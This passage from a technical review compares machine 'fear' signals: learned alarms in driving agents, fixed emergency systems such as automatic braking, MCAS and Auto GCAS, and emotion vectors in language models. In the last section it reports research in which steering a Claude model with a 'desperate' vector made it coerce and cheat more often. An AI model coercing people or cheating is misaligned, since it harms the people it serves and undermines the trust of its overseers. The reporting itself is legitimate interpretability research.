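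Suppose β is 0.7 and a car approaches a parked truck on each of two streets. Both times it predicts a 0.3 chance of a violation with an uncertainty of 0.2, so its fear is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.27. Suppose also that the threshold can range from 0.2 to 0.5. On the first street, which is familiar, ρ is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.44, so the car keeps control. On the second, where the car's predictions have been failing, ρ is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.23, so the expert takes over.

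In signal detection terms, unfamiliarity lowers the criterion. This is reasonable, because a reassuring forecast deserves less trust when the model has recently been wrong. But SAGE may count the same unfamiliarity twice, since it can raise σ̂ while lowering τ. The threshold also reacts late, because the car can measure a prediction error only after seeing what happened. In one test the car chose an action every half second, and at 50 kilometres an hour it would travel about seven metres in that time.

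Once the expert has control, it keeps it for a short period, so that the two do not swap back and forth with every flicker of fear. SAGE then trains the car to copy the expert, giving each example a weight of

exp(Q(expert's action) − Q(car's own action))

where Q is the estimated long-run reward. An expert action worth one point more than the car's own gets a weight of about 2.7, and one worth a point less gets about 0.37. SAGE can therefore give less weight to an expert's poor decisions, provided that its own estimates of value are sound.

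Hu and colleagues also penalize crashes during training by a fixed amount, large enough that any course of action leading to a crash scores worse than any that stays safe. This penalty would discourage crashes even if the fear signal had no effect.

### SAGE in hostile traffic, behind a truck and on a robot

For their main comparison, Hu and colleagues used 500 short traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, the self-driving car company. They trained on 400 scenes and kept 100 for testing. They also made hostile versions, in which surrounding vehicles drove more dangerously, for example by cutting in just ahead of the car. SAC is a standard reinforcement learning method with no fear signal.

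| Test scenes | SAC | FNI-RL | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision rate, ordinary traffic | 21.2% | 12.4% | 8.8% |
| Collision rate, hostile traffic | 43.8% | 29.0% | 13.2% |
| Average speed, hostile traffic | 8.38 m/s | 8.07 m/s | 7.94 m/s |

In hostile traffic, SAGE had 70% fewer collisions than SAC while driving only about 5% slower, so lower speed alone does not explain the difference. SAGE also completed 79.6% of the hostile scenes, compared with 46.8% for SAC. It still collided in about one scene in eight, which is a very high rate, although Hu and colleagues had designed these scenes to cause collisions.

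Another test, in the driving simulator CARLA, closely resembles the example of the pedestrian and the truck. A pedestrian walked out from in front of a large parked truck that had blocked the car's view, a kind of hazard the car had not met before. A standard agent kept colliding even after long training, and its behaviour fluctuated. SAGE called on its expert in the early encounters and became steadily safer. It slowed down sharply at first, then sped up again as it learned how to respond. This shows that SAGE can learn to handle one rare hazard by meeting it repeatedly, which is easier than reacting well to a hazard it has never seen.

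Hu and colleagues also tested a small wheeled robot indoors. In two tasks it had to get through a narrow gap or around a barrier, and in two others a moving vehicle crossed or cut into its path. They tested each method 20 times on each task.

| | Still obstacles | Moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| HG-DAgger | 37 of 40 | 33 of 40 |
| Multi-Hug RL | 36 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
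| TEB | 40 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| SAC | 25 of 40 | 22 of 40 |

TEB is a conventional route planner that does not learn. It was as reliable as SAGE around still obstacles but failed more than half the time when something moved. HG-DAgger and Multi-Hug RL both learn from human corrections.

The robot had no failures in 80 attempts, but its true failure rate could still be nearly 4%, and it was moving at less than half a metre a second. The most interesting result came from repeated practice on one of the moving obstacles. The robot started by copying the expert's usual emergency response, which was to stop abruptly when the other vehicle crossed. Over nine rounds of driving and retraining, it learned a better response, which was to pass behind the vehicle.

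### How much the fear signal contributed

The gap between SAGE and SAC does not measure the value of the fear signal, because SAGE also has expert demonstrations, the crash penalty and extra training data from its world model. Hu and colleagues did not test a version without the fear signal. An informative comparison would give the expert control for the same amount of time at random moments, or whenever a simple measure such as time to collision fell below a limit.

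The expert may have provided a large part of the benefit. In one experiment, the car learned one route for 1,000 practice drives and then switched to another. SAC and FNI-RL got much worse after the switch, while SAGE got only slightly worse and recovered sooner. But SAGE's expert after the switch was a network that had already trained on the second route, and the other two systems had no such help.

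The robot tests offer a fairer comparison because they include HG-DAgger, which also learns from an expert. In 80 attempts, SAGE had 33 more successes than SAC but only 10 more than HG-DAgger. This suggests that expert help explains much of the gap between SAGE and SAC, though SAGE and HG-DAgger also differ in other ways. FNI-RL, which has a fear signal but no expert, achieved nearly half of SAGE's reduction in collisions in hostile traffic. This hints that the fear signal helps too, but FNI-RL also has a world model and an opposing agent that SAC lacks.

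The fear signal probably helped by determining when the system asked for a demonstration. Most driving is uneventful, so an expert who took over at random would mainly demonstrate routine driving. In the route experiment, fear and takeovers both rose after the switch and fell as the car learned, as expected of a useful signal.

These results provide less evidence about how well fear works as a live alarm. The expert took no part in the final evaluation of the route experiment or when the car later drove four sample Waymo hazards, so the improvement in those cases came from what the car had learned. Collision rates do not measure how many dangers the alarm caught or how often it called the expert unnecessarily.

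There is also a weakness in the uncertainty half of the signal. Hu and colleagues want σ̂ to show what the world model does not know for lack of experience. The usual way to find this out is to see how much the networks disagree. If each network n predicts an average μₙ with a spread σₙ, the total uncertainty is

total variance = average of σₙ² + variance of the μₙ

The second term measures disagreement between the networks. SAGE leaves it out and averages only the spreads of their predictions. Suppose three networks predict that a gap between two cars will be 2, 10 and 18 metres, each with a spread of one metre. The predictions differ widely, but σ̂ is only 1. If all three instead predict 10 metres with a spread of four, σ̂ is 4, although the predictions are identical. The signal could therefore be low in an unfamiliar situation and high in a familiar one that is naturally unpredictable.

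The changing threshold makes up for some of this because it compares predictions with what happened, but it cannot help with the first surprise. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the fear signal may be wrong when sensors fail or a scene is highly unusual, causing a late or unnecessary takeover.

### Mild and strong fear in Brain-SAD

Rong and colleagues' system, Brain-SAD, calculates fear in much the same way, from predicted collision risk and average predicted spread over several imagined steps. It therefore has the same weakness in measuring uncertainty. When fear is mild, a long-term controller weighs progress against risk, but when fear is strong, an emergency controller takes over and brakes.

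Two running totals choose between the controllers. Rong and colleagues name them after the brain chemicals noradrenaline and serotonin, but they work as simple measures of nervousness and calm:

nervousness = η × previous nervousness + γ × fear

calm = η × previous calm + γ × (1 − fear)

Brain-SAD learns the values of η and γ, which can differ between the two equations. The emergency controller takes over when nervousness exceeds calm. Because each total carries over part of its previous value, a momentary spike in fear may not trigger the brakes, but braking for a real danger may also be delayed. Suppose η is 0.8 and γ is 0.2 in both equations, and fear jumps to its maximum while the car is completely calm. Nervousness exceeds calm after four steps, or about 0.4 seconds in these simulations. If nervousness has reached its maximum when the danger disappears, it takes another four steps to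 fall below calm. Until then, the emergency controller stays in control because of earlier fear, much as a driver can remain shaken after a near miss.

The long-term controller considers several possible actions and shifts towards those with more reward and less fear. It multiplies the original probability of each action by

exp((reward − λ × fear cost)/T)

where a smaller T makes the shift stronger. Take two actions that start out equally likely, with λ at 3 and T at 1. Driving through a gap has a reward of 10 and a fear cost of 0.8, while waiting has a reward of 9 and a fear cost of 0.1. On reward alone, the car would favour the gap by 2.7 to 1. With fear included, it favours waiting by 3 to 1. Brain-SAD limits how far each update can move the controller from its previous behaviour.

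The emergency controller looks for nearby vehicles that are on course to hit the car soon. For each one it works out the braking needed to keep a minimum distance:

braking = (closing speed)² / (2 × (distance − minimum distance))

For a vehicle 15 metres away, with a closing speed of 10 metres a second and a minimum distance of 5 metres, the required deceleration is 5 metres per second squared, which is hard braking. The controller picks the action closest to its original plan that brakes at least this hard. This rule is hand-written from ordinary physics, like those in many emergency braking systems, and the learned fear signal determines when the car uses it.

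Rong and colleagues tested Brain-SAD at simulated intersections without traffic lights. At the busiest one, it got through without a collision 97.1% of the time and took 28.1 seconds, compared with 93.5% and 30.9 seconds for FNI-RL. Over six intersections in a row, it succeeded 94.0% of the time and took 100 seconds, compared with 92.2% and 121 seconds for FNI-RL. Rong and colleagues argue that FNI-RL does worse because its fear signal depends only on the current situation, whereas Brain-SAD's also depends on what the car is about to do. They reproduced the competing systems themselves, so the comparison depends on how accurately they did so.

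Unlike Hu and colleagues, they removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Each figure below is the success rate over three rounds of 150 drives.

| Version of Brain-SAD | Simpler intersection | Harder intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 98.7% | 97.6% |
| Both controllers, without prediction to guide the switch | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Long-term controller only | 97.8% | 97.3% |
| Long-term controller only, without fear cost | 96.7% | 93.6% |
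| Emergency controller only | 95.3% | 93.3% |
| Emergency controller only, without required braking | 93.1% | 92.0% |
| Emergency controller only, without any limits | 86.7% | 82.0% |

Adding the fear cost to the long-term controller helped at both intersections, but more at the harder one, where it prevented about 17 failures in 450 drives. This is the best evidence from either driving system that a fear signal can improve safety by shaping ordinary decisions.

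The switch to emergency braking improved safety less. At the harder intersection, the complete system succeeded in only one more of 450 drives than the long-term controller alone, though it was much faster, taking 22.3 seconds instead of 29.8. Without prediction to guide it, the switch became nearly random, and the car did worse than it would have with no emergency controller. An emergency response can therefore make a system less safe if it is poorly triggered.

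Removing all the limits on the emergency controller caused the largest drop in success, but most of that drop had little to do with fear. Removing the required braking lowered success by only one or two percentage points. The rest came from removing limits on steering and acceleration that are the same in every scene.

Brain-SAD also left little room for error. At the harder intersection, its median time to collision was 1.0 second, compared with 1.7 seconds for Hybrid-Driving, a system that uses a large language model and succeeded almost as often (97.1%). Rong and colleagues describe their car as "somewhat aggressive". This style of driving may work in a simulator, but on a real road a slippery surface or a faulty sensor could use up that one-second margin.

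### Whether "fear" is more than an estimate of risk

In some systems, "fear" is only a name. *Enhanced Emotion Enabled Cognitive Agent Based Rear End Collision Avoidance Controller* (Riaz and Niazi, 2017) describes a prototype car with a "fear intensity" that depended mainly on its distance from the car ahead. The number could have been called "closeness" without changing how the car drove. At low fear the car could accelerate freely, at medium fear it accelerated gently and slowed more readily, and at high fear it braked.

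SAGE's F is also an estimate of risk, with some uncertainty added. It is affect-like because it can interrupt the car's plan, bring in another controller and determine which experiences the car learns from.

SAGE and Brain-SAD are a poor match for affect in one respect, because their cars have no slower reasoning process that a quick alarm could preempt. They compute fear by predicting the next few moments with several networks, which is closer to brief planning than to a gut reaction. The experiments therefore test whether fear improves learning and the choice of controller, but not whether it saves time.

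Fear could also differ from a risk estimate by having its own memory. A standard agent combines rewards and punishments into one value, so later gains can cancel out an early injury. Mahajan and Seymour explain that a separate punishment system prevents this because later rewards cannot overwrite what it has learned. Lipton and colleagues' permanent store of dangerous situations has a similar purpose. Mahajan and Seymour also describe experiments in which a robot that learned early to avoid pain was better at reaching its goals later.

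*Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (Mahajan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested the value of such a system more directly. A simulated agent had to cross a grid to reach a reward while avoiding painful squares. One part of the agent learned from both rewards and pain. A second part, the fear system, learned only from pain and always pushed the agent to withdraw. A number ω set the fear system's influence, from none at 0 to complete control at 1.

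With ω fixed at 0.5, the agent encountered less pain over 1,000 attempts than an agent without fear, but it took more steps to reach the reward. With ω at 0.9, its bias toward withdrawal was so strong that it wandered for a long time without finding the reward and encountered more pain on the way.

The best agent changed ω as it learned. It kept a running average of how wrong its recent predictions had been and gave fear more influence when the average was high. This agent was almost as safe as the one with ω fixed at 0.5 and reached the reward in far fewer steps. Fear's influence was strong early on and weaker later, but it never disappeared, because one move in ten randomly went in the wrong direction and some surprises were unavoidable.

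SAGE lowers its threshold for much the same reason, so these simulations support that part of its design. They also separate the effects of fear and expert help, which the driving experiments could not do. But a small grid is far simpler than a road, and withdrawing on the grid was usually safe, unlike braking in front of a lorry.

Mahajan and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 28 people who had to touch or avoid virtual reality jellyfish that could cause real pain. Some jellyfish hurt people half the time whatever they did, then became avoidable in the second half of the experiment. A model in which fear had more influence when outcomes were uncertain fitted people's choices and reaction times well. Mahajan and colleagues present this as a basic test of the idea, and it does not show that fear's greater influence under uncertainty improved people's decisions.

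A separate memory for harm can also make it harder for an agent to discover larger rewards. In another simulation, the agent could turn left for a reward of 0.1 or right for a reward of 1 that lay beyond a painful patch. The patch carried a penalty of at least 0.5, but the right side was still slightly better after accounting for the penalty and the longer journey. An agent without fear visited both sides about equally often. When fear had a larger fixed influence, the agent explored the right side less and became less able to learn that the larger reward was there. This avoidance is good if the painful patch stands for injured pedestrians, but bad if it stands for a few seconds of uncomfortable driving. The fear system will respond to both in the same way unless its designers give them very different penalties.

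## Fixed emergency responses in cars and aircraft

Many cars and some fighter aircraft already have automatic emergency responses that involve nothing like fear. Engineers decide in advance what triggers the response and what the machine then does, and the best of these systems save lives. But in three well-documented failures, responses that are usually cautious killed airline passengers, dragged an injured pedestrian along a road and blocked a city's streets. Only one failure began with a false alarm; in the other two, the machine correctly detected a problem but responded to it wrongly.

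### How automatic emergency braking decides

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver has not reacted, or adds force if the driver is braking too gently. This is the definition in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), a rule from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator.

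A common trigger for automatic braking is a time to collision below a certain limit. The time to collision is the distance to the obstacle divided by the closing speed, so a car 20 metres from a stationary lorry and approaching it at 10 metres a second has two seconds left.

The right limit depends on speed. A car with a closing speed of *v* that can slow down by *a* metres per second every second needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. Dividing that distance by *v* gives the time to collision at which it must start braking:

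*v*/(2*a*)

In hard braking on a dry road, *a* is about 8 metres per second squared. A car closing at 10 metres a second must start braking 0.6 seconds before it would otherwise collide, while one closing at 28 metres a second (about 62 mph) must start 1.7 seconds before. Swerving takes roughly the same time at any speed. Moving two metres sideways at a sideways acceleration of 4 metres per second squared takes one second.

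At the lower speed, therefore, the car can wait until it is too late for the driver to swerve. At 62 mph it has to brake about 0.7 seconds before the last chance to swerve, when an attentive driver may be just about to change lanes. These figures leave out sensor and brake delays, which make the problem worse. A system that must prevent crashes at high speed will more often brake unnecessarily unless it gets better at predicting what the driver and the obstacle will do.

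### How many crashes it prevents

The largest estimates come from *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) by PARTS, a partnership between car manufacturers and the US government. PARTS linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police crash reports from 16 states.

Police reports don't show how far each car drove without crashing, so the analysts compared rear-end crashes with a type of crash that automatic braking should not affect. If cars without the system had 40 rear-end crashes for every 100 of the other type, and cars with it had 20, the estimated reduction would be 50%. They also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

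| Crashes | Estimated reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Running into the vehicle ahead, all crashes | 49.1% | 48.5% to 49.7% |
| The same, with moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8% to 56.8% |
| The same, with serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2% to 46.9% |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar, any injury | 8.5% | 3.6% to 13.2% |
| The same, with serious or fatal injury | 10.0% | 1.5% to 17.8% |

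The system is also improving. It prevented an estimated 45.5% of rear-end crashes in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and 51.6% in those from 2021 to 2023. The analysts knew only whether a car had left the factory with the system, not whether it was on when the car crashed, so the system may prevent more crashes when it is on.

The results for pedestrians are much weaker. A pedestrian can step out with less than a second to spare, as in the truck example, and is harder to detect than a car. Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025) reports on tests by the motoring organisation AAA that found the systems still struggled to detect pedestrians in the dark. High-visibility clothing sometimes made detection less likely. Braking harder would not fix this, and a lower threshold for braking would not help if the sensors have picked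 up almost nothing.

### Braking for no reason

NHTSA has investigated several Honda models whose owners say the car braked hard with nothing in front of it. It had received 1,294 complaints about the CR-V and the Accord by the time it upgraded its investigation of those models. After adding reports from Honda and removing duplicates, it counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related.

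A second investigation covers an estimated 295,125 Honda Insights and Passports. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) counts 475 vehicles with a report of inadvertent braking, or about one in 620. Three of the reports allege a crash. Honda replied that some customers may not have understood the system and its limitations. Many owners said that dealers could not reproduce the problem or told them the car was operating normally.

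The dealers may have been right, because even a well-set alarm sometimes sounds for nothing. The complaints can't show whether this braking system was well set, since many drivers never report false braking and nobody knows how many times each car braked correctly. The PARTS estimates also leave out some of the harm, because they cover crashes in which the equipped car ran into something but not those in which another driver hit a car that had braked for no reason.

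The same trade-off is behind a long dispute over the US rule. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) explain in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that in May 2024 NHTSA required nearly all new cars and light trucks to have automatic braking by September 2029. These vehicles must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in darkness. They must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. NHTSA estimates that the rule would prevent at least 360 deaths and more than 24,000 injuries a year.

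Manufacturers replied that the required speeds might not be feasible and would cause more mistaken braking, according to Automotive News' *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say* (2024). Their trade association went to court in January 2025, and the case is on hold. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed giving major manufacturers until September 2031 to comply. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* says this is because model year 2025 cars did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light in preliminary tests. NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the proposal "an unnecessary delay", according to Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026). The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA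 adopts the proposal.

The manufacturers have a financial interest in a weaker rule, but stopping-distance calculations support their point about speed. Extra time will help only if they use it to improve detection. Otherwise, they can reduce false braking only by accepting more crashes.

### Waiting until the last moment

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they lose consciousness, become disoriented or fixate on a target. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, such crashes account for 75% of deaths in the F-16. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes over and pulls the aircraft up. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes.

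The software keeps predicting the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and climbed immediately, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. It takes control only when this escape path would barely clear the terrain. The US Air Force's Air Combat Command requires that the system "should only activate when required to prevent ground collisions". Fighter pilots often dive and fly low on purpose, so a system that kept interrupting them would itself be dangerous.

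A jet diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres a second will lose about 140 metres of height before it levels out, if it can curve upwards at four times the acceleration of gravity. A system that always reacted at 1,000 metres would take control more than eight seconds before it needed to, interrupting many dives that the pilot intended to end safely.

Waiting also gives Auto GCAS better evidence. A pilot who is awake and means to pull up has nearly always started by the last moment, so a jet that is still diving probably has a pilot who cannot or will not act in time. Waiting therefore makes the system more sensitive as well as stricter. The delay has almost no downside, because the escape maneuver works as well at the last moment as it would have eight seconds earlier.

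The last safe moment to act is easier to calculate when an aircraft is heading for the ground than in most other emergencies, because the ground does not move and engineers know precisely how the aircraft will respond to its controls. A car cannot reliably calculate how long it can wait before reacting to a pedestrian, who may speed up, stop or turn back.

On its *Auto GCAS* page, F-16 manufacturer Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The laboratory's count is one lower for each, perhaps because it is older. In one case, described by Air & Space Forces Magazine, a pilot passed out during a training manoeuvre and the system rolled the jet upright. That case is unusually clear evidence of a benefit, since an unconscious pilot could not have recovered alone. The counts do not include needless activations, so they cannot be used to judge how rare false alarms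 are in practice.

### The Cruise taxi that pulled over

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian in the lane next to a driverless Cruise taxi. Carrier Management (2024) reports that the driver's car was about one car length ahead of the taxi and that the impact threw the pedestrian into the taxi's path.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate the crash. Exponent concluded that the taxi had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car before the first collision. The error came after the taxi hit her, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. The software classified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over towards the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The taxi had stopped after detecting her, according to Fortune (2024), but then set off again with her pinned between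 its wheels and dragged her 20 feet (about six metres). She survived with severe injuries.

According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was. Outsiders have only a redacted version of Exponent's analysis (Koopman, 2024), which limits how closely they can check this account.

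Pulling over after a minor side impact is normally sensible because it gets the passengers out of moving traffic and clears the lane. But it is safe only if nobody is under the car or in its way, and a car's information about its surroundings is least reliable in a collision. Staying still would have blocked a lane for a few minutes. When Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles, it told NHTSA that the collision detection system could make a car try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary". The system had detected that the car hit something, but the way it chose between the two emergency responses was faulty.

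### MCAS and the single sensor

*Case Study Lion Air 610* (Albright, 2019) reports that the Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which would have made it unstable in some rare conditions. Boeing added the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this. MCAS used the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The wing stalls if this angle gets too large, so MCAS pushed the nose down when the reading was high. Pushing the nose down is the right action in a real stall, and the crew of Air France flight 447 needed to do it.

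Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a badly calibrated replacement sensor, the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports. The aircraft was not stalling, but the sensor's false readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The plane crashed into the Java Sea after 13 minutes, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after MCAS again responded to a false reading, killing 157 people.

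The aircraft had a second sensor on the other side. According to Code7700, a website for pilots, the two flight control computers alternated, and the active one used only its own side's reading, although it could have obtained the other. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) describes nine contributing factors that Indonesian investigators identified, including this design.

AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Boeing assumed pilots would respond to a malfunction within three seconds, as US guidance allowed, but the Lion Air crew took longer. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed, so the crew faced an emergency they could not have rehearsed. In simulators, pilots handle this kind of emergency least consistently.

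One brief nose-down push at a safe height is a modest intervention, but repeated pushes near the ground, when the aircraft isn't stalling, are among the most dangerous things an automatic system can do. MCAS could not detect its own error. The angle-of-attack reading stayed high however far the nose dropped, and the system responded each time as if the aircraft were stalling again.

Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, according to World of Aviation. If each sensor gives a falsely high reading on one flight in 10,000 and the faults are independent, both will do so on only one flight in 100 million. The calculation fails when the sensors share a cause of error, as when ice blocked the airspeed probes on flight 447. When two sensors disagree, something is wrong but it isn't clear which one to believe, so the sensible default is for MCAS to do nothing.

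### Waymo's cars in the dark

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected as many as 130,000 customers and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

The cars read the dark traffic lights correctly. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that they treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights on the day of the power cut. But a car sometimes also sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that its choice is safe. The power cut produced so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

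When a single car stops at a broken traffic light, requesting help is a good precaution that takes a few seconds, but the wait depends on how many other cars are also requesting help. Suppose 20 workers each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can handle 40 a minute. If 30 requests arrive each minute, the wait is short. If 50 arrive, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, a car joins a queue of 300 and waits seven and a half minutes, during which it can block the road.

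The stopped cars also got in each other's way. Stanford CIS notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the operator treats each car as independent. Waymo eventually suspended the service and told its cars to pull over and park. Mission Local (2025) reports that they were back on the roads on Sunday afternoon. This power cut mostly caused delays, but Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of frozen taxis could be dangerous after an earthquake, flood or fire.

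Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" when it was first deploying its cars. It is now giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out.

### What makes a fixed response safe

The five systems suggest that a fixed emergency response is safest when its trigger is reliable, it ends quickly, it does little harm if the alarm is false, and someone can cancel it.

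| | Trigger | If the response is wrong | Who can cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | Good for vehicles, weaker for pedestrians | A short, hard braking | The driver, in many cars by pressing the accelerator |
| Auto GCAS | Very strong evidence by the time it acts | A short climb | The pilot |
| Cruise pullover | Real collision, wrongly classified | A moving car with someone possibly beneath it | Nobody at the wheel |
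| MCAS | One sensor | Repeated pushes towards the ground | Pilots who did not know it existed |
| Waymo confirmation | Correctly detected dark lights | A stop of unknown length in traffic | Remote staff with a backlog |

Strength in one of the four respects can make up for weakness in another. Automatic braking has a far from perfect trigger, but a needless brake is over in seconds and usually hurts nobody. A full automatic landing takes much longer, so the ability to cancel it matters more. AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshapes Light Aircraft Market* (2026) describes the first real emergency in which Garmin's landing system took over. The system engaged on a twin turboprop when the cabin altitude exceeded safe levels. The two pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, but given the ice, mountains and poor visibility around them, they let the system land the aircraft near Denver. MCAS was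 weak in all four respects, which helps explain how a single bad sensor could lead to a crash.

Whether a default is harmless also depends on the circumstances. Stopping is a good default for a car that has just hit someone, but a bad one for a hundred cars at busy junctions or for any car on a railway crossing. Engineers have to work out what even a response that seems cautious would do in each situation where the alarm might sound, including situations where the alarm is correct.

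### Where learning would help

A learned signal could help most by reducing needless braking. On a bend, a car may briefly point straight at a vehicle parked beside the road, and a simple limit on time to collision would treat this as an emergency. A system trained on many bends could learn that a car in this position usually steers past, which would reduce false alarms without missing more real dangers. Many cars already use trained networks to recognise obstacles, so the gain might be modest. Mistakes would also be harder to diagnose, and dealers already struggle to reproduce those owners report.

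A learned fear signal might have kept the Cruise taxi where it was after the collision. The car had been tracking the pedestrian, but after the impact its record of her position was wrong. A fear signal that stayed high for a while, as in Brain-SAD, could have registered that something was badly wrong even though the software had misclassified the impact. This would have prevented the dragging only if high fear made the car stay still. If high fear had triggered a pullover, the car would have started dragging her sooner.

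Learning alone would not have fixed MCAS, because a network that received the same false reading would probably have reached the same conclusion. A second sensor was a simpler remedy. It might have helped to check for the kind of mismatch that made the fire officer leave the burning house, where water had less effect than it should have. If the nose keeps dropping while the measured angle of attack stays high, the reading is probably wrong. A learned model of how the aircraft normally responds could catch this error, but so could a simple limit on how many times MCAS may act.

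A learned fear signal could have made things worse in San Francisco. SAGE, the driving system that calls on an expert when its fear signal is high, lowers its threshold for doing so when its recent predictions have been poor. With the traffic lights out, every car in a fleet running copies of such a system might predict poorly at the same time and ask the same few people for help.

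## Representations of fear, calm and desperation in AI models

Training can leave an AI model with something like a fear signal that no engineer designed. Researchers have found patterns of activity inside language models that correspond to emotions such as "afraid", "calm" and "desperate", and they can strengthen or weaken these patterns while a model is running. Adding fear to a small vision model made it label many more damaged buildings as unsafe, but it got no better at telling which buildings were unsafe. Adding desperation to a version of Anthropic's language model Claude made it coerce and cheat more often, and adding calm made it do so less often.

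### How researchers find and steer an emotion vector

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and updates the list at every layer. By the later layers, the numbers reflect the meaning of the text so far and influence which token comes next. An emotion vector is a direction in these numbers, meaning a set of changes that tend to occur together when the text involves a particular emotion.

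Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each one, in which a character feels that emotion. They then fed the stories back into the model, recorded its activity, and calculated

vector for "afraid" = average activity on "afraid" stories − average activity across all the emotions

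The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short stories. The researchers also removed patterns that were prominent in emotionally neutral text.

Suppose a model's activity consisted of two numbers instead of thousands, and averaged (5, 3) for "afraid" stories and (4, 0) for all the stories. The fear vector is the difference, (1, 3), so fear mostly raises the second number. To measure how strongly a new text activates the vector, researchers multiply the matching numbers and add the results. Activity of (2, 4) scores 2 × 1 + 4 × 3 = 14, while activity of (4, 1) scores 4 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 7.

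Steering uses the same vector to change the model's activity as it runs:

new activity = old activity + α × vector

A positive α adds the fear vector and a negative one subtracts it. The prompt and the trained network stay the same, so any change in behaviour comes from the added vector. But almost any large disturbance can change what a model does, so a good experiment also tests a random vector of the same length for comparison.

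Sofroniew and colleagues checked that their vectors respond to meaning and not just to emotional words. In one test, a user says they have taken some Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous in large amounts, and only the dose changes between prompts. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. In another version, the user feels great and wants more, but the "terrified" vector was still more active at 8,000 milligrams than at 1,000, so it was tracking the danger rather than the user's mood.

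The researchers took many of these measurements just before the first word of the model's reply. Across eight test messages, the vectors' activity at that point closely predicted the reply's emotional content (a correlation of 0.87). A signal of danger can therefore be present before the model has written any reasoning.

The vectors also influence the model's choices. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had a 50% chance of being chosen over another would then have about a 77% chance with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

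### Adding fear to a model that inspects buildings

*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether fear could correct a model's tendency to underreport danger. The model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, is a fairly small open model that reads images and text. It graded each of 65 earthquake-damaged buildings as safe, restricted or unsafe. It first wrote a structured description of the photographs, then chose a grade using that description, similar past cases and inspection rules. According to the published labels, 37 were unsafe.

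Zhou computed the fear vector by subtracting the model's average activity on neutral photographs from its average activity on photographs of frightening scenes. Zhou had first removed pictures of damaged buildings and disasters, so that the vector would not simply detect rubble. Without steering, the model flagged 10 of the 37 unsafe buildings and none of the other 28. When Zhou added half of the fear vector throughout the grading, the model flagged 28 of the unsafe buildings and 10 of the others.

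Because the false-alarm rate without steering is zero, Zhou applies a small-sample correction, adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. Without steering, this gives

hit rate = 10.5/38 = 27.6%, false-alarm rate = 0.5/29 = 1.7%

d′ = −0.594 − (−2.115) = 1.52

c = −½(−0.594 − 2.115) = +1.35

With fear, the corrected rates are 28.5/38 = 75.0% and 10.5/29 = 36.2%, so

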